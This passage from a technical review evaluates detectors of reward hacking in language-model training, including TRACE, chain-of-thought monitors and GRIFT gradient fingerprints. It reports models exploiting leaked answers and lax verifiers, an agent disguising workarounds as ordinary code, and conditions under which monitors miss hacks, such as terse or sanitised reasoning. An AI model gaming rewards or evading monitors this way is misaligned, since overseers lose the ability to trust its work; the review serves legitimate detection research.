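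The mathematics score is probably too high, because the honest group included the responses to leak-free prompts mentioned earlier. A model that copied whenever it could would still tend to get low TRACE scores on those prompts, since they contain no answer to copy. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to real training, where only some of the data has a flaw. They either leaked answers in about a quarter of the training problems or used the lax verifier for half of them. TRACE's F1 rose above 0.8 soon after hacking appeared and stayed higher than the monitor's, although the honest group again included responses to prompts with no loophole.

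They also propose using TRACE to discover unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two clusters by TRACE score and gave samples from both to a language model, which correctly identified the leaked problem IDs. But the instructions had already told the language model that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method would find a loophole nobody suspected. It does show that the clusters lined up with the leak, since clusters based on the monitor's verdicts did not reveal it.

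### When low effort is not hacking

TRACE assumes that hacking takes less effort than solving the task. Effort means the share of the model's written reasoning that it needs before it can earn the reward. This share is only loosely related to how much computation the model does.

If a model can answer an easy problem at once but writes a page of reasoning anyway, it gets a high score without hacking. Wang, Joshi and colleagues call this overthinking and suggest measuring it on clean questions, then adjusting the threshold. In their runs, the scores of models trained without a loophole stayed flat, or fell with GRPO, even though a better model needs less reasoning, which could raise its score. But they had chosen hard problems for fairly small models, and a stronger model might behave differently.

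Detection is also less reliable on multiple-choice questions. Random guesses earn some reward before the model has done any reasoning, and Wang, Joshi and colleagues observed that models trained on closed-ended questions relied less on their reasoning.

The opposite error, missing a hack, can occur when the hack itself takes work. An agent that must search through files for an answer key cannot earn the reward until it finds the key, so its curve may look like an honest solver's. For complicated loopholes, Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest asking the model to wrap up its reasoning instead of answering immediately, but they did not test this. This method and chain-of-thought monitoring partly make up for each other's failures, because a chain-of-thought monitor is most likely to catch laborious hacks, where the policy has to write out the steps.

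Both detectors fail if there is no reasoning to examine. In one programming environment, the verifier accepted any program containing the word "else", and the smallest model learned to skip reasoning entirely. TRACE can also miss hacks if the model already exploited leaks before training, because that earlier exploitation raises the detection threshold.

TRACE requires more access than a monitor does. It needs the verifier and a way to insert text into the policy's reasoning, so it can't be used on many commercial models. It also requires generating many more answers, which in the invented example above would mean 25 short answers for each response.

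### Removing the reasoning

A more direct way to find out how much a monitor depends on the reasoning is to delete it. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, did this with transcripts of agents working on command-line tasks, such as configuring a server. They told agents built on three frontier models to look for ways to pass each task's checks without solving it as intended. This produced 3,632 hacks in 331 environments, which they compared with 2,352 honest solutions by agents without that instruction. GPT-5.4 then judged three versions of each hack:

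| Version | What the judge could read | AUC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Instruction to hack, reasoning, actions | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Sanitised | Rewritten reasoning, actions | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Stripped | Actions only | 0.92 | 0.44 |

The AUC falls only slightly, but recall almost halves. Recall at a low false-positive rate matters more here than AUC, because a monitor that flags many honest responses would be impractical.

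*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites the fall from 0.82 to 0.44 as a sign that the judge pays attention to the wrong parts of the transcript. That fall overstates the effect of the reasoning, because the original version also contained the instruction to hack. Comparing 0.62 with 0.44 is fairer, since neither version includes that instruction, but the rewriting removed explicit mentions of hacking, which a monitor could normally use. Belenky and colleagues also found that about a third of the sanitised transcripts still mentioned the agent's adversarial assignment. Agents that learn to hack during training have no such assignment to mention, so the experiment does not establish how much their reasoning would help a monitor.

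Other judges depend on the reasoning to different degrees. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from their transcripts, a strong judge's AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.950, while a much smaller judge's rose from 0.779 to 0.849. Perhaps plausible explanations misled the smaller judge more easily. The strong judge's AUC dropped to 0.645 when it was given only the reasoning, so most of the evidence it used was in the rest of the transcript.

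Belenky and colleagues, at the company Tamarillo, wanted a cheaper detector than a frontier model. They trained a small encoder, a network that converts each transcript into a list of 128 numbers called an embedding. Training placed the embeddings of two transcripts further apart the more the transcripts differed on three facts: whether the agent earned the reward, whether it hacked, and whether it had instructions to hack. They then froze the encoder and fitted logistic regression, a simple classifier, to the embeddings.

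With the sanitised reasoning included, the classifier caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. On a subset of the same test transcripts, it caught 91%, while a GPT-5.4 judge caught 71%. The classifier costs an estimated ten-thousandth as much per transcript as the judge, though this was not measured. Without the reasoning, the classifier's recall fell to 9%. A new encoder trained without reasoning reached 23%, below the 44% that Bercovich and colleagues report for their judge.

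The classifier may also have done well because it learned to recognise rewritten text, since a language model had rewritten the reasoning in every hack but not in the honest transcripts. Belenky and colleagues rewrote the reasoning in 30 hacks that the classifier had caught, and it still caught 23. Rewriting honest transcripts in the same way would have been a better test, because a classifier that had learned the style would start to flag them.

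### Monitoring frontier models in 2026

Newer models can be harder to monitor because they write less. When OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer what Astra did, or why, from its reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor and read the reasoning, the actions or the whole transcript. In some tests, OpenAI changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. As in earlier work, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions. But they did worse on Astra's transcripts than on Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes almost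 none, and left out evidence the monitor needed. Much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length.

Some of it remained. In a medical test, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave what looked like an independent justification. This is close to implicit hacking, except that it happened outside training. In a coding test for reward hacking, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not consider this wording proof of deliberate concealment, and attributes most of the difference on short reasoning in that test to where the monitor's cutoff was set.

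OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but saw no evidence that it could hide reasoning inside unrelated text. The risk may therefore be largest for tasks that take little reasoning. This fits the experiment with leaked expressions, in which the monitor missed the hacks that required no reasoning.

Future models may write out even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported concern among AI safety experts about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing text. Several worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning was completely unreadable. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises.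 It names activation monitoring as one possible alternative to reading the chain of thought.

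## How a gradient fingerprint is computed and scored

In April 2026, Wang, Pham and colleagues published GRIFT (Gradient Fingerprint), a detector for hacks that are hard to see in the text. GRIFT takes a set of responses from one checkpoint and computes a gradient for each. It compresses each gradient into 1,024 numbers, the response's fingerprint, and sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model then reads a few responses from each cluster to judge which contains more hacks. Each response gets a score based on how close its fingerprint is to the centre of each cluster.

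GRIFT requires access to the model's weights to compute gradients, but unlike TRACE, it does not require the model to generate new text.

### The gradient of one response

GRIFT starts from the loss of a response y to a prompt x:

```
L(y | x; θ) = −log πθ(y | x)
```

The loss is the negative log-probability of the response, including its chain of thought, so a probable response has a low loss. The loss is summed only over response tokens, but the probability of each token depends on the prompt. A leaked answer in the prompt can therefore change the gradient even if the response never mentions the leak.

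The gradient of this loss is closely related to the GRPO update. A single rollout with advantage A contributes

```
contribution to the update ∝ A × ∇θ log πθ(y | x) = −A × ∇θ L(y | x; θ)
```

Apart from its sign and scale, the gradient is therefore the push that the response would give the weights if training rewarded it.

The two formulas imply this link, but Wang, Pham and colleagues do not state it. They describe the gradient only as the direction that would make the response more likely. The link assumes that the current policy generated the rollout. It leaves out GRPO's two safeguards and the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes and usually scales each weight's change separately.

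### Choosing five layers

Wang, Pham and colleagues expect much of the full gradient to be redundant, so they use only the five layers that change the activations most. To find them, they compare the activation h that each layer produces at a token with the activation from the layer before:

```
cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)
s_ℓ = average of cos(h_t^(ℓ−1), h_t^(ℓ)) over tokens t, then over responses
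```

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the vector u, and cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 if a layer turns the activation (3, 4) into (4, 3), and 0 if the layer turns it into (−4, 3). Doubling the activation to (6, 8) gives a similarity of 1 because the direction has not changed. GRIFT keeps the five layers with the lowest s_ℓ.

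The rule comes from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), in which Li, Zhao and colleagues tried to find the training examples responsible for a model's bad behaviour. They used only the layer with the lowest similarity. Their method traced factual errors better in layers with low similarity, but the choice of layer made little difference when they traced harmful answers.

The rule averages over all responses, both hacks and solutions, so it selects layers that contribute a lot to processing the text in general. These may not be the layers where hacking and solving differ most. Still, the selection seems to help, since GRIFT was more accurate on AR-LSAT with five layers than with all of them.

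### Taking gradients on adapters

Even five layers contain many millions of weights. To reduce the number further, GRIFT uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that researchers normally use to fine-tune models cheaply. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, which together form an adapter:

```
W′ = W + (α / r) × B A
```

If W is a d_out × d_in matrix, B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in, where r is the rank. α is a fixed scale. Wang, Pham and colleagues set r to 32 and α to 64, so the factor α/r is 2. A 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix has about 4.2 million entries, while its adapter has 131,072, or about 3% as many.

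GRIFT attaches adapters to the attention matrices in the five layers. These matrices control which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position and what information it takes from them. GRIFT then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to only the entries of A and B.

Let G be the gradient that the full matrix W would have had. The chain rule gives

```
gradient for B = (α / r) × G Aᵀ
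gradient for A = (α / r) × Bᵀ G
```

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. LoRA training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that the correction is zero and the adapter does not change the model at first. With B at zero, the gradient for A is zero as well. The intuition is that the model multiplies the output of A by B, so a small change to A has no effect on the loss while B is zero. A small change to B does have an effect, because A already contains non-zero numbers. It is also possible to start with A at zero and random numbers in B, a case that *HRP* (2025) covers, and then B gets the zero gradient.

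Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Adapter Placement* that, with the usual initialization, the gradient for B is the full gradient G projected through the random matrix A. In the example above, this projection reduces 4.2 million numbers to 65,536. This compression could lose the difference between hacks and solutions, but the paper also shows that AᵀA, averaged over random initializations, is a multiple of the identity matrix. The inner product of two gradients, which measures how well they line up, therefore shrinks on average by the same factor for every pair. A single random initialization can still depart from this average.

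Training through an adapter also moves the weights differently from training W directly. With plain gradient descent and step size η, the first step is

```
full fine-tuning:  change in W = −η × G
LoRA:              change in W = −η × (α / r)² × G AᵀA
```

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) gives the derivation for LoRA, and *LoRA-GA²* (2026) interprets AᵀA as an operator that compresses the gradient. If RLVR trains all the weights, the adapter's gradient is therefore only a compressed version of the gradient that the response would produce for those weights.

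Wang, Pham and colleagues do not state how they initialised the adapters. If they used the usual initialisation, the gradients for A are all zero, and all the information in a fingerprint comes from B. These zeros do not affect GRIFT, which only compares gradients with one another. However, a method that ranks individual weights by the size of their gradient would never choose any from A. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem.

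The other possibility is that Wang, Pham and colleagues trained the adapters before taking the gradients. They refer to "learned LoRA matrices", which could mean this or only that the matrices are trainable. *LESS* (2024), an earlier method for choosing training data, first trains its adapters on 5% of the data. Training first would give both matrices non-zero gradients, but those gradients would belong to a slightly different model from the one that wrote the responses. Wang, Pham and colleagues also list a dropout rate of 0.1, which sets a random tenth of the adapter's inputs to zero during training. If dropout was active when they took the gradients, the same response would get a slightly different fingerprint each time.

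The attention matrices may not give GRIFT a strong signal. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much gradient an adapter would receive at each of 252 matrices in Qwen3-8B. In one dataset, a single matrix in the feed-forward part of layer 6, the part that processes each token separately, accounted for 15% to 18% of the total, while the attention matrices received relatively little. If smaller Qwen models are similar, GRIFT leaves out the part of the model where gradients are largest.

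However, a large gradient is not necessarily informative. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a model on five tasks in sequence and allowed only a tenth of the weights in B to change. In all seven runs, the model forgot more of the earlier tasks, as measured by its loss, when they chose the weights with the largest gradients than when they chose weights at random. Their aim was different, but the result casts doubt on using gradient size to judge which weights matter.

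### Projection and scaling

Let g̃ be the list of all the adapter gradients for one response. With four square matrices of the size above in each of five layers, g̃ would have about 2.6 million entries. GRIFT multiplies it by a fixed random matrix M with d = 1,024 rows and scales the result to length 1:

```
F(x, y, θ) = Norm( (1 / √d) × M g̃ ),   where Norm(v) = v / ‖v‖
```

Each of the 1,024 numbers is a random mixture of all the entries of g̃. Wang, Pham and colleagues do not specify the random numbers in M. *LESS* uses +1 and −1 with equal probability, as does *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025), which uses gradients to measure how varied a training set is. A small example with +1 and −1 shows why the projection preserves useful information despite the mixing.

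Suppose g̃ is (3, 4), which has length 5. One row of M might add the two entries, giving 7, and another might subtract them, giving −1. Their squares, 49 and 1, average 25, which is the square of the original length. With millions of entries and random signs, the average over 1,024 rows has a typical error of at most √(2/1024), or about 4%, of the squared length. The factor 1/√d in the formula turns the sum of squares into this average.

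The same argument applies to the difference between two gradients, because projecting the difference is the same as projecting each gradient and then subtracting. The random projection therefore also approximately preserves distances between gradients. This is an instance of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The number of rows needed depends on the number of vectors and the acceptable error, but not on how many entries each original vector has. Fingerprints are comparable only if all responses use the same M and the same adapters.

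Scaling the gradient to length 1 keeps its direction and discards its size. Much of the variation in size is unrelated to hacking. For example, Li and colleagues found that shorter responses had larger gradients when they averaged the loss over tokens. GRIFT sums the loss over tokens instead, but the scaled gradient is the same either way, because dividing a gradient by the number of tokens does not change its direction.

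A gradient's length carries some information, because a response that the policy already produces almost every time tends to have a small gradient. A hack that the model has thoroughly learned could therefore have a smaller gradient than one it has just discovered. Scaling hides this difference and magnifies any noise in a very small gradient. In the data from Wang, Pham and colleagues, scaling seems to have removed little useful information. On Big-Math at training step 5, the gradients had an average length of 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for honest solutions, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 in each group. At step 10, the averages were 0.27 for hacks and 0.22 for honest solutions.

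The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so two fingerprints are close together exactly when they point in similar directions.

### Clustering and labelling

GRIFT sorts the fingerprints with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, set to find two clusters. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose two provisional centres.
2. Assign each fingerprint to the nearer centre.
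3. Move each centre to the average of the fingerprints assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

K-means uses no information about hacking. It tends to split the responses by the largest difference between their fingerprints, which could be hacking but could also be topic or style. Wang, Pham and colleagues also tried other clustering methods on Big-Math at step 10. A Gaussian mixture, which models each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points, reached an F1 of 0.758, compared with 0.750 for k-means. They kept k-means because the difference was small and the best method varied from step to step. With four clusters instead of two, the F1 of k-means fell to 0.631.

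To label the clusters, GRIFT gives an expert the 16 responses nearest to each centre. Wang, Pham and colleagues used GPT-5.3 in place of a human expert, with the same instructions as their chain-of-thought monitor and no description of the loophole. It labelled each response as hacking, non-hacking or unclear. The cluster with the larger share of non-hacking labels becomes the non-hacking cluster, and the other becomes the hacking cluster. These 32 labels provide the outside information about correctness that every detector needs, according to the theorem by Moya and colleagues.

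GRIFT therefore still depends on a judge that reads the responses, but the judge's task is easier than an ordinary monitor's. It only has to label more responses as honest in the right cluster, so it can misjudge many responses without changing the result. The table shows the share of responses in each Big-Math cluster that GPT-5.3 and the counterfactual test classified as honest, averaged over four random seeds.

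| Training step | GPT-5.3, non-hacking cluster | GPT-5.3, hacking cluster | Counterfactual test, non-hacking cluster | Counterfactual test, hacking cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 44% | 80% | 36% |
| 10 | 75% | 39% | 82% | 34% |
| 15 | 77% | 33% | 75% | 23% |
| 20 | 55% | 31% | 47% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.3 ranked the clusters correctly at every step, even on the programming problems, where it greatly overestimated the share of honest responses in one cluster. At step 20 on Big-Math, however, the gap of 24 percentage points amounts to only about 4 responses out of 16. If the expert ranked the clusters the wrong way round, the detector would flag mostly honest solutions and pass most of the hacks. Such a mistake is most likely when the hacks are completely implicit, which is also when GRIFT would be most useful. Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that even implicit hacks often contain small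 inconsistencies that an expert can notice.

The cluster labels are also only relative. At step 20, the counterfactual test classified more than half of the responses in the "non-hacking" cluster as hacks. Conversely, in a training run without any hacking, K-means would still return two clusters, and the rule would label one of them as hacking unless they tied. A user could check whether the expert had found hacks in that cluster, but the published procedure does not include this check.

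### The score

The final step gives each response a score between 0 and 1. Let d⁺ be the squared distance from its fingerprint to the centre of the non-hacking cluster, and d⁻ the squared distance to the centre of the hacking cluster. The score is

```
S = exp(−d⁻) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−d⁻))
```

Suppose d⁺ is 0.9 and d⁻ is 0.5, so that the fingerprint is closer to the hacking centre. Then exp(−0.5) is 0.607, exp(−0.9) is 0.407, and

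```
S = 0.607 / (0.407 + 0.607) = 0.60
```

A high score therefore indicates hacking. Wang, Pham and colleagues write in their introduction that the score is higher for non-hacking responses, but their explanation next to the formula matches the formula. Anyone who implemented the formula but interpreted the scores according to the introduction would discard non-hacking responses and keep hacking ones.

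Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−d⁻) gives a simpler form:

```
S = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d⁺ − d⁻)))
```

Only the difference between the two distances matters. If they are equal, the score is 0.5, so flagging every response above 0.5 gives the same result as assigning each response to the nearer centre. The difference can also be written in terms of the fingerprint F and the two centres, μ⁺ for non-hacking and μ⁻ for hacking:

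```
d⁺ − d⁻ = 2 F · (μ⁻ − μ⁺) + ‖μ⁺‖² − ‖μ⁻‖²
```

The last two terms are the same for every response, so GRIFT ranks responses by how far their fingerprints lie along the direction from the non-hacking centre to the hacking centre.

Wang, Pham and colleagues call the score a probability of belonging to the hacking cluster, but the formula does not fit scores to the actual frequency of hacks, so a score of 0.60 does not mean a 60% chance that the response is a hack. Since fingerprints have length 1, no squared distance can exceed 4, and the score always lies between 0.018 and 0.982. Typical scores are probably much closer to 0.5.

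### Why hacking might change the gradient

Wang, Pham and colleagues hypothesise that a model computes differently when it exploits a loophole, and that this difference appears in the gradient. The way a gradient is built makes the idea plausible. For one weight matrix, the gradient over a response is

```
G = Σ_t δ_t a_tᵀ
```

where a_t is the activation that enters the matrix at token t, and δ_t measures how the loss would change if the matrix's output at that token changed. The gradient thus combines what the model was processing at each token with how its output would have to change to make the response more likely.

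In the earlier example of the seven books, the model wrote a product that equals 96 but gave its value as 48, the leaked answer. An honest model would have used its own working to get the value, whereas the hacking model presumably used the problem ID in the prompt. Its activations would then differ from the honest model's even if the surrounding text were the same. Because attention carries information between tokens, this difference might well affect the gradients of the attention matrices.

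The difference could also be very small. The sum covers every token in the response, and Big-Math responses average about 290 words. If only the final number depends on the leak, hundreds of ordinary tokens could hide its effect. GRIFT is more likely to detect the hack if the model uses the leak from the start, so that it influences the whole response. Results from TRACE suggest that this sometimes happens, since the model could already give the leaked answer when forced to answer before it had finished reasoning.

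Earlier research on training data suggests another way to understand the clusters. Jung and colleagues start from a result by Pruthi and colleagues, which estimates how training on one example z affects another example z′:

```
fall in the loss of z′ after training on z ∝ ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)
```

If two responses have similar gradients, training on one also makes the other more likely. GRIFT's hypothesis would imply that rewarding one hack tends to encourage other hacks more than it encourages honest solutions. This is plausible when every hack uses the same trick, such as copying the problem ID, but less obvious on AR-LSAT, where the "hacks" include lucky guesses and many kinds of faulty reasoning.

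Jung and colleagues also tested what kind of variety gradients reflect by generating two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems. The first used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of people that shape a problem's topic and wording), which gave it many types of reasoning but a narrow range of subjects. The second used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. On samples of 10,000 problems, the first set scored higher for diversity on their gradient-based measure, at 63 versus 52. The second scored slightly higher on a measure based on text embeddings.

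This result is encouraging for GRIFT because it suggests that topic and wording do not dominate the gradient. But the types of reasoning in that experiment were visible in the text, whereas an implicit hack may contain the same written steps as an honest solution and differ only in where the answer came from. Jung and colleagues also measured the diversity of whole datasets, which is easier than classifying a single response.

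Wang, Pham and colleagues cite two detectors from 2024, GradSafe and Gradient Cuff, that use gradients to recognise jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to ignore its safety training. Both are precedents for classifying a single text by its gradient, although they classify the prompt rather than the response. Most of GRIFT's individual steps also have precedents. *LESS* combined LoRA gradients with random projection, and Jung and colleagues applied k-means to projected gradients. GRIFT's main novelty is using the clusters to detect reward hacking and labelling them by reading a few examples.

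Li and colleagues provide the most serious evidence against using weight gradients. They argue that one example's effect is spread so thinly over the weights that noise obscures it. In one test, 5% of the training examples had a short trigger in the prompt and a response with altered sentiment, and each method had to find the examples that caused the model's later reaction to the trigger. With Qwen2.5-7B, only about 10 of the 100 examples that *LESS* ranked highest contained the trigger. All 100 did with Li and colleagues' own method, which combines activations with gradients taken with respect to activations instead of weights. They think the other methods failed because the clean and altered examples were so similar, and implicit hacks are similarly hard to distinguish from honest solutions.

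Each of GRIFT's centres is an average over many fingerprints, which should cancel some of the noise. *LESS* lacked this advantage in this test. Wang, Pham and colleagues compared GRIFT with clustering based on activations, but not with gradients with respect to activations, so it is unclear whether gradients with respect to the weights are the better choice.

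## How well gradient fingerprints detected hacking

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT on checkpoints from the part of training when hacking was spreading but not yet universal. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for the leaked-answer mathematics and programming problems, and Qwen3-4B for the AR-LSAT logic questions. GRIFT had a higher F1 score than both TRACE and a chain-of-thought monitor on all three sets of problems.

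| Setting | Training steps | GRIFT | TRACE | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 5 to 25 | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.40 |
| Programming (APPS) | 75 to 375 | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.10 |
| Mathematics (Big-Math) | 5 to 15 | 0.67 to 0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

TRACE's programming score matches the one in its own paper, but its mathematics score is far lower than the F1 near 1.0 that Wang, Joshi and colleagues reported there. They started measuring only once the hacking model earned more reward than a model trained without the leak, whereas GRIFT's tests began earlier. They also added responses to leak-free prompts to the honest group, which made their task easier. TRACE's first author also co-wrote the GRIFT paper, so a badly run baseline is unlikely to explain the lower score.

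### A stronger monitor might have closed the gap

The monitor was Qwen2.5-72B for mathematics and AR-LSAT, and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B for programming. Both date from 2024. GRIFT used a much stronger model, GPT-5.3, to read the 32 examples used to decide which cluster to call hacking. Wang, Pham and colleagues describe their monitor as representative of text-based methods, not as the best possible one. They also note that having a model like GPT-5 read every response would cost much more than having it read 32.

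Cost is a fair reason to prefer GRIFT, but on the programming problems, gradients may not reveal much that a strong model would miss when reading the responses. GPT-5.3 called 94% to 100% of its sample from one cluster non-hacking, and at most 16% of its sample from the other, so it divided these examples almost exactly as the gradients did. If it had agreed as closely on the remaining responses, GPT-5.3 alone would have scored about as well as GRIFT. The agreement might be weaker there, since GPT-5.3 read only the responses nearest each cluster's centre. Still, much of the gap between GRIFT's 0.80 and the monitor's 0.10 could come from the choice of a weak monitor.

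This explanation fits the mathematics result less well. At step 5, GPT-5.3 labeled nearly half of its sample from the hacking cluster as non-hacking, so its labels would not have reproduced the clusters.

Newer monitors do well on other data. Quan and colleagues compute the AUC separately for each of their six sources and then average the results. The best average they report is 0.951, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, an inexpensive model. None of the six sources is one of GRIFT's three settings, so there is still no direct comparison between these monitors and GRIFT.

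### Gradients compared with activations and text

On Big-Math, Wang, Pham and colleagues also replaced the gradients with other inputs. They clustered text embeddings and labelled the clusters in the same way. They did the same with activations from the five layers that GRIFT uses. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on those activations with labelled examples. The F1 scores were:

| Detector | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
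|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Activations, clustered | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Text embeddings, clustered | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Activations, linear classifier | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Clustered activations are the most informative comparison because they use the same layers and labelling procedure as GRIFT and differ mainly in the input. Gradients did better by 0.12, 0.10 and 0.06 at the first three checkpoints and slightly worse at the fourth. This is the best available evidence that gradients add information beyond activations, but it comes from one model on one dataset.

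The linear classifier's scores near 0.49 are oddly low, and they are poor evidence that activations lack information about reward hacking. Wang, Pham and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier cannot detect reward hacking, but assigning each response to the nearer of two centres, as the clustering does, is itself a linear rule. A linear classifier could therefore have copied the clustering and scored 0.65 at step 5. With labels to learn from, it should have done at least as well. It may have had too few training examples, or its test set may have had a different mix of hacks and honest responses.

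### The collapse at step 20

GRIFT's F1 fell to 0.16 when 92% of the Big-Math responses were hacks. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute this to k-means, which prefers groups of similar size. The preference follows from what k-means minimises, the total squared distance from each point to its centre. Splitting n points into groups of n₁ and n₂ reduces that total by

```
reduction = (n₁ × n₂ / n) × D²
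```

where D is the distance between the two centres. For 100 responses of which 8 are honest, separating the honest ones from the hacks gives a reduction of 7.36 × D². An even split along some other difference, such as topic, gives 25 × D². K-means will therefore choose the even split unless the centres of hacks and honest responses are at least 1.84 times as far apart as the centres of the two topics.

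An even split would also explain the score. If k-means put 50 responses in each group without regard to hacking, about four of the eight honest responses would land in the group labelled non-hacking. With honest responses as the positive class, the F1 would be 2 × 4 / (50 + 8) = 0.14. The actual F1 of 0.16 corresponds to between four and five honest responses in that group, so GRIFT would be barely better than chance.

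But the clusters described in the same paper look uneven. At step 20, 47% of the non-hacking cluster and 4.5% of the hacking cluster passed the counterfactual test. These shares can average 8% only if the non-hacking cluster holds about 8% of the responses, and the F1 for honest responses would then be about 0.48. The published F1 and cluster shares probably come from different sets of responses, or the 92% does not apply to one of them.

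Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that failing this late matters little because a developer would want to intervene earlier. That seems right if the developer knows how far hacking has spread, which a detector is partly meant to reveal. The same weakness should appear when hacking begins, because k-means has as much trouble isolating 8 hacks among 92 honest responses as 8 honest responses among 92 hacks. The smallest share of hacks in any set the paper describes is 18%, so GRIFT's success at "early" detection does not show that it works while hacks are still rare.

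On AR-LSAT, GRIFT declined less sharply, from 0.83 at step 10 to 0.77 at step 25. Wang, Pham and colleagues plotted the fingerprints with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. They saw roughly two groups at step 10 and three at step 25, and two-way clustering cannot represent three groups. The third group might be a distinct kind of bad reasoning, although t-SNE can make groups look more separate than they are.

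### Comparing GRIFT with a constant label

An F1 score means little without knowing what a detector with no information would get. If a share p of the responses belongs to the positive class, the one the detector is supposed to find, then a detector that puts every response in that class has precision p and recall 1. Its score is

```
F1 = 2p / (1 + p)
```

Wang, Pham and colleagues do not report this baseline or state which class they treat as positive. The values in the two middle columns below were calculated for this report by applying the formula to the class shares in the paper.

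| Setting and step | Hacks | Always "hack", hacks positive | Always "honest", honest positive | GRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT, 5 | 226 of 258 (88%) | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| AR-LSAT, 10 | 201 of 248 (81%) | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Big-Math, 5 | 109 of 370 (29%) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Big-Math, 10 | 69 of 394 (18%) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Big-Math, 20 | 92% | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Programming, 300 | 81% | 0.90 | 0.32 | about 0.80 |

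In every row, GRIFT scores higher than a detector that always gives one label and lower than a detector that always gives the other. So whether GRIFT beats a detector with no information depends on which class is treated as positive.

For Big-Math, the positive class is almost certainly honest responses. At step 20, the text embeddings had an F1 of 0.15 and GRIFT had 0.16, while labeling every response honest would score 0.15. If hacks were the positive class, an F1 of 0.16 would mean that GRIFT had missed more than nine tenths of them. If honest responses are the positive class, a detector that labeled every response honest would have beaten GRIFT at steps 5 and 10.

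The F1 scores for programming appear to treat hacking as the positive class. At most 59% of the non-hacking cluster passed the counterfactual test, so a detector that used this cluster to find honest responses would have a precision of at most 0.59. Even with perfect recall, its F1 would be at most 0.74, below the reported 0.80. The monitor's score of about 0.10 also fits, if the monitor missed nearly all the hacks. But with hacking as the positive class, a detector that labeled every response a hack would score 0.90 at step 300, higher than GRIFT.

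The positive class is less certain for AR-LSAT. If it were honest responses, an F1 of 0.83 at step 5 would require a cluster of at most 45 of the 258 responses, even if that cluster contained all 32 honest ones. K-means is unlikely to split the responses that unevenly, so the positive class is probably hacking here too. If so, labeling every response as hacking would again score higher than GRIFT.

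The class shares are unreliable. According to the paper's text, hacking increases gradually, reaching 78% on AR-LSAT by step 30 and 92% on Big-Math by step 20. But the hacking counts in the table above drop from step 5 to step 10 in both settings, and on AR-LSAT they start above the level reported for step 30. The counts come from comparing response lengths, and Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how they built the dataset. If they computed F1 on sets with a different balance, the constant-label scores would also change.

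The fingerprints still contain information about hacking. Unlike a constant label, GRIFT separates responses into two clusters that differ greatly. On programming at step 300, 56% of one cluster and 9% of the other passed the counterfactual test. GRIFT also did better than TRACE when Wang, Pham and colleagues used each detector to select Big-Math responses for fine-tuning. Of the responses GRIFT selected, 88% passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% of TRACE's, though a detector can raise this share by selecting fewer responses.

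F1 scores depend on the class balance and on which class is treated as positive, so they are a poor measure of how much information the gradient fingerprints contain about hacking. GRIFT gives each response a continuous score, so Wang, Pham and colleagues could have reported an AUC, which depends on neither.

### How clean the "clean" cluster is

GRIFT also missed many hacks on the programming tasks. At the five checkpoints that Wang, Pham and colleagues tested, 41% to 45% of the non-hacking cluster failed the counterfactual test. GPT-5.3 had labeled nearly all of its sample from this cluster non-hacking, so a user who relied on those labels would have wrongly believed that the cluster contained almost no hacks.

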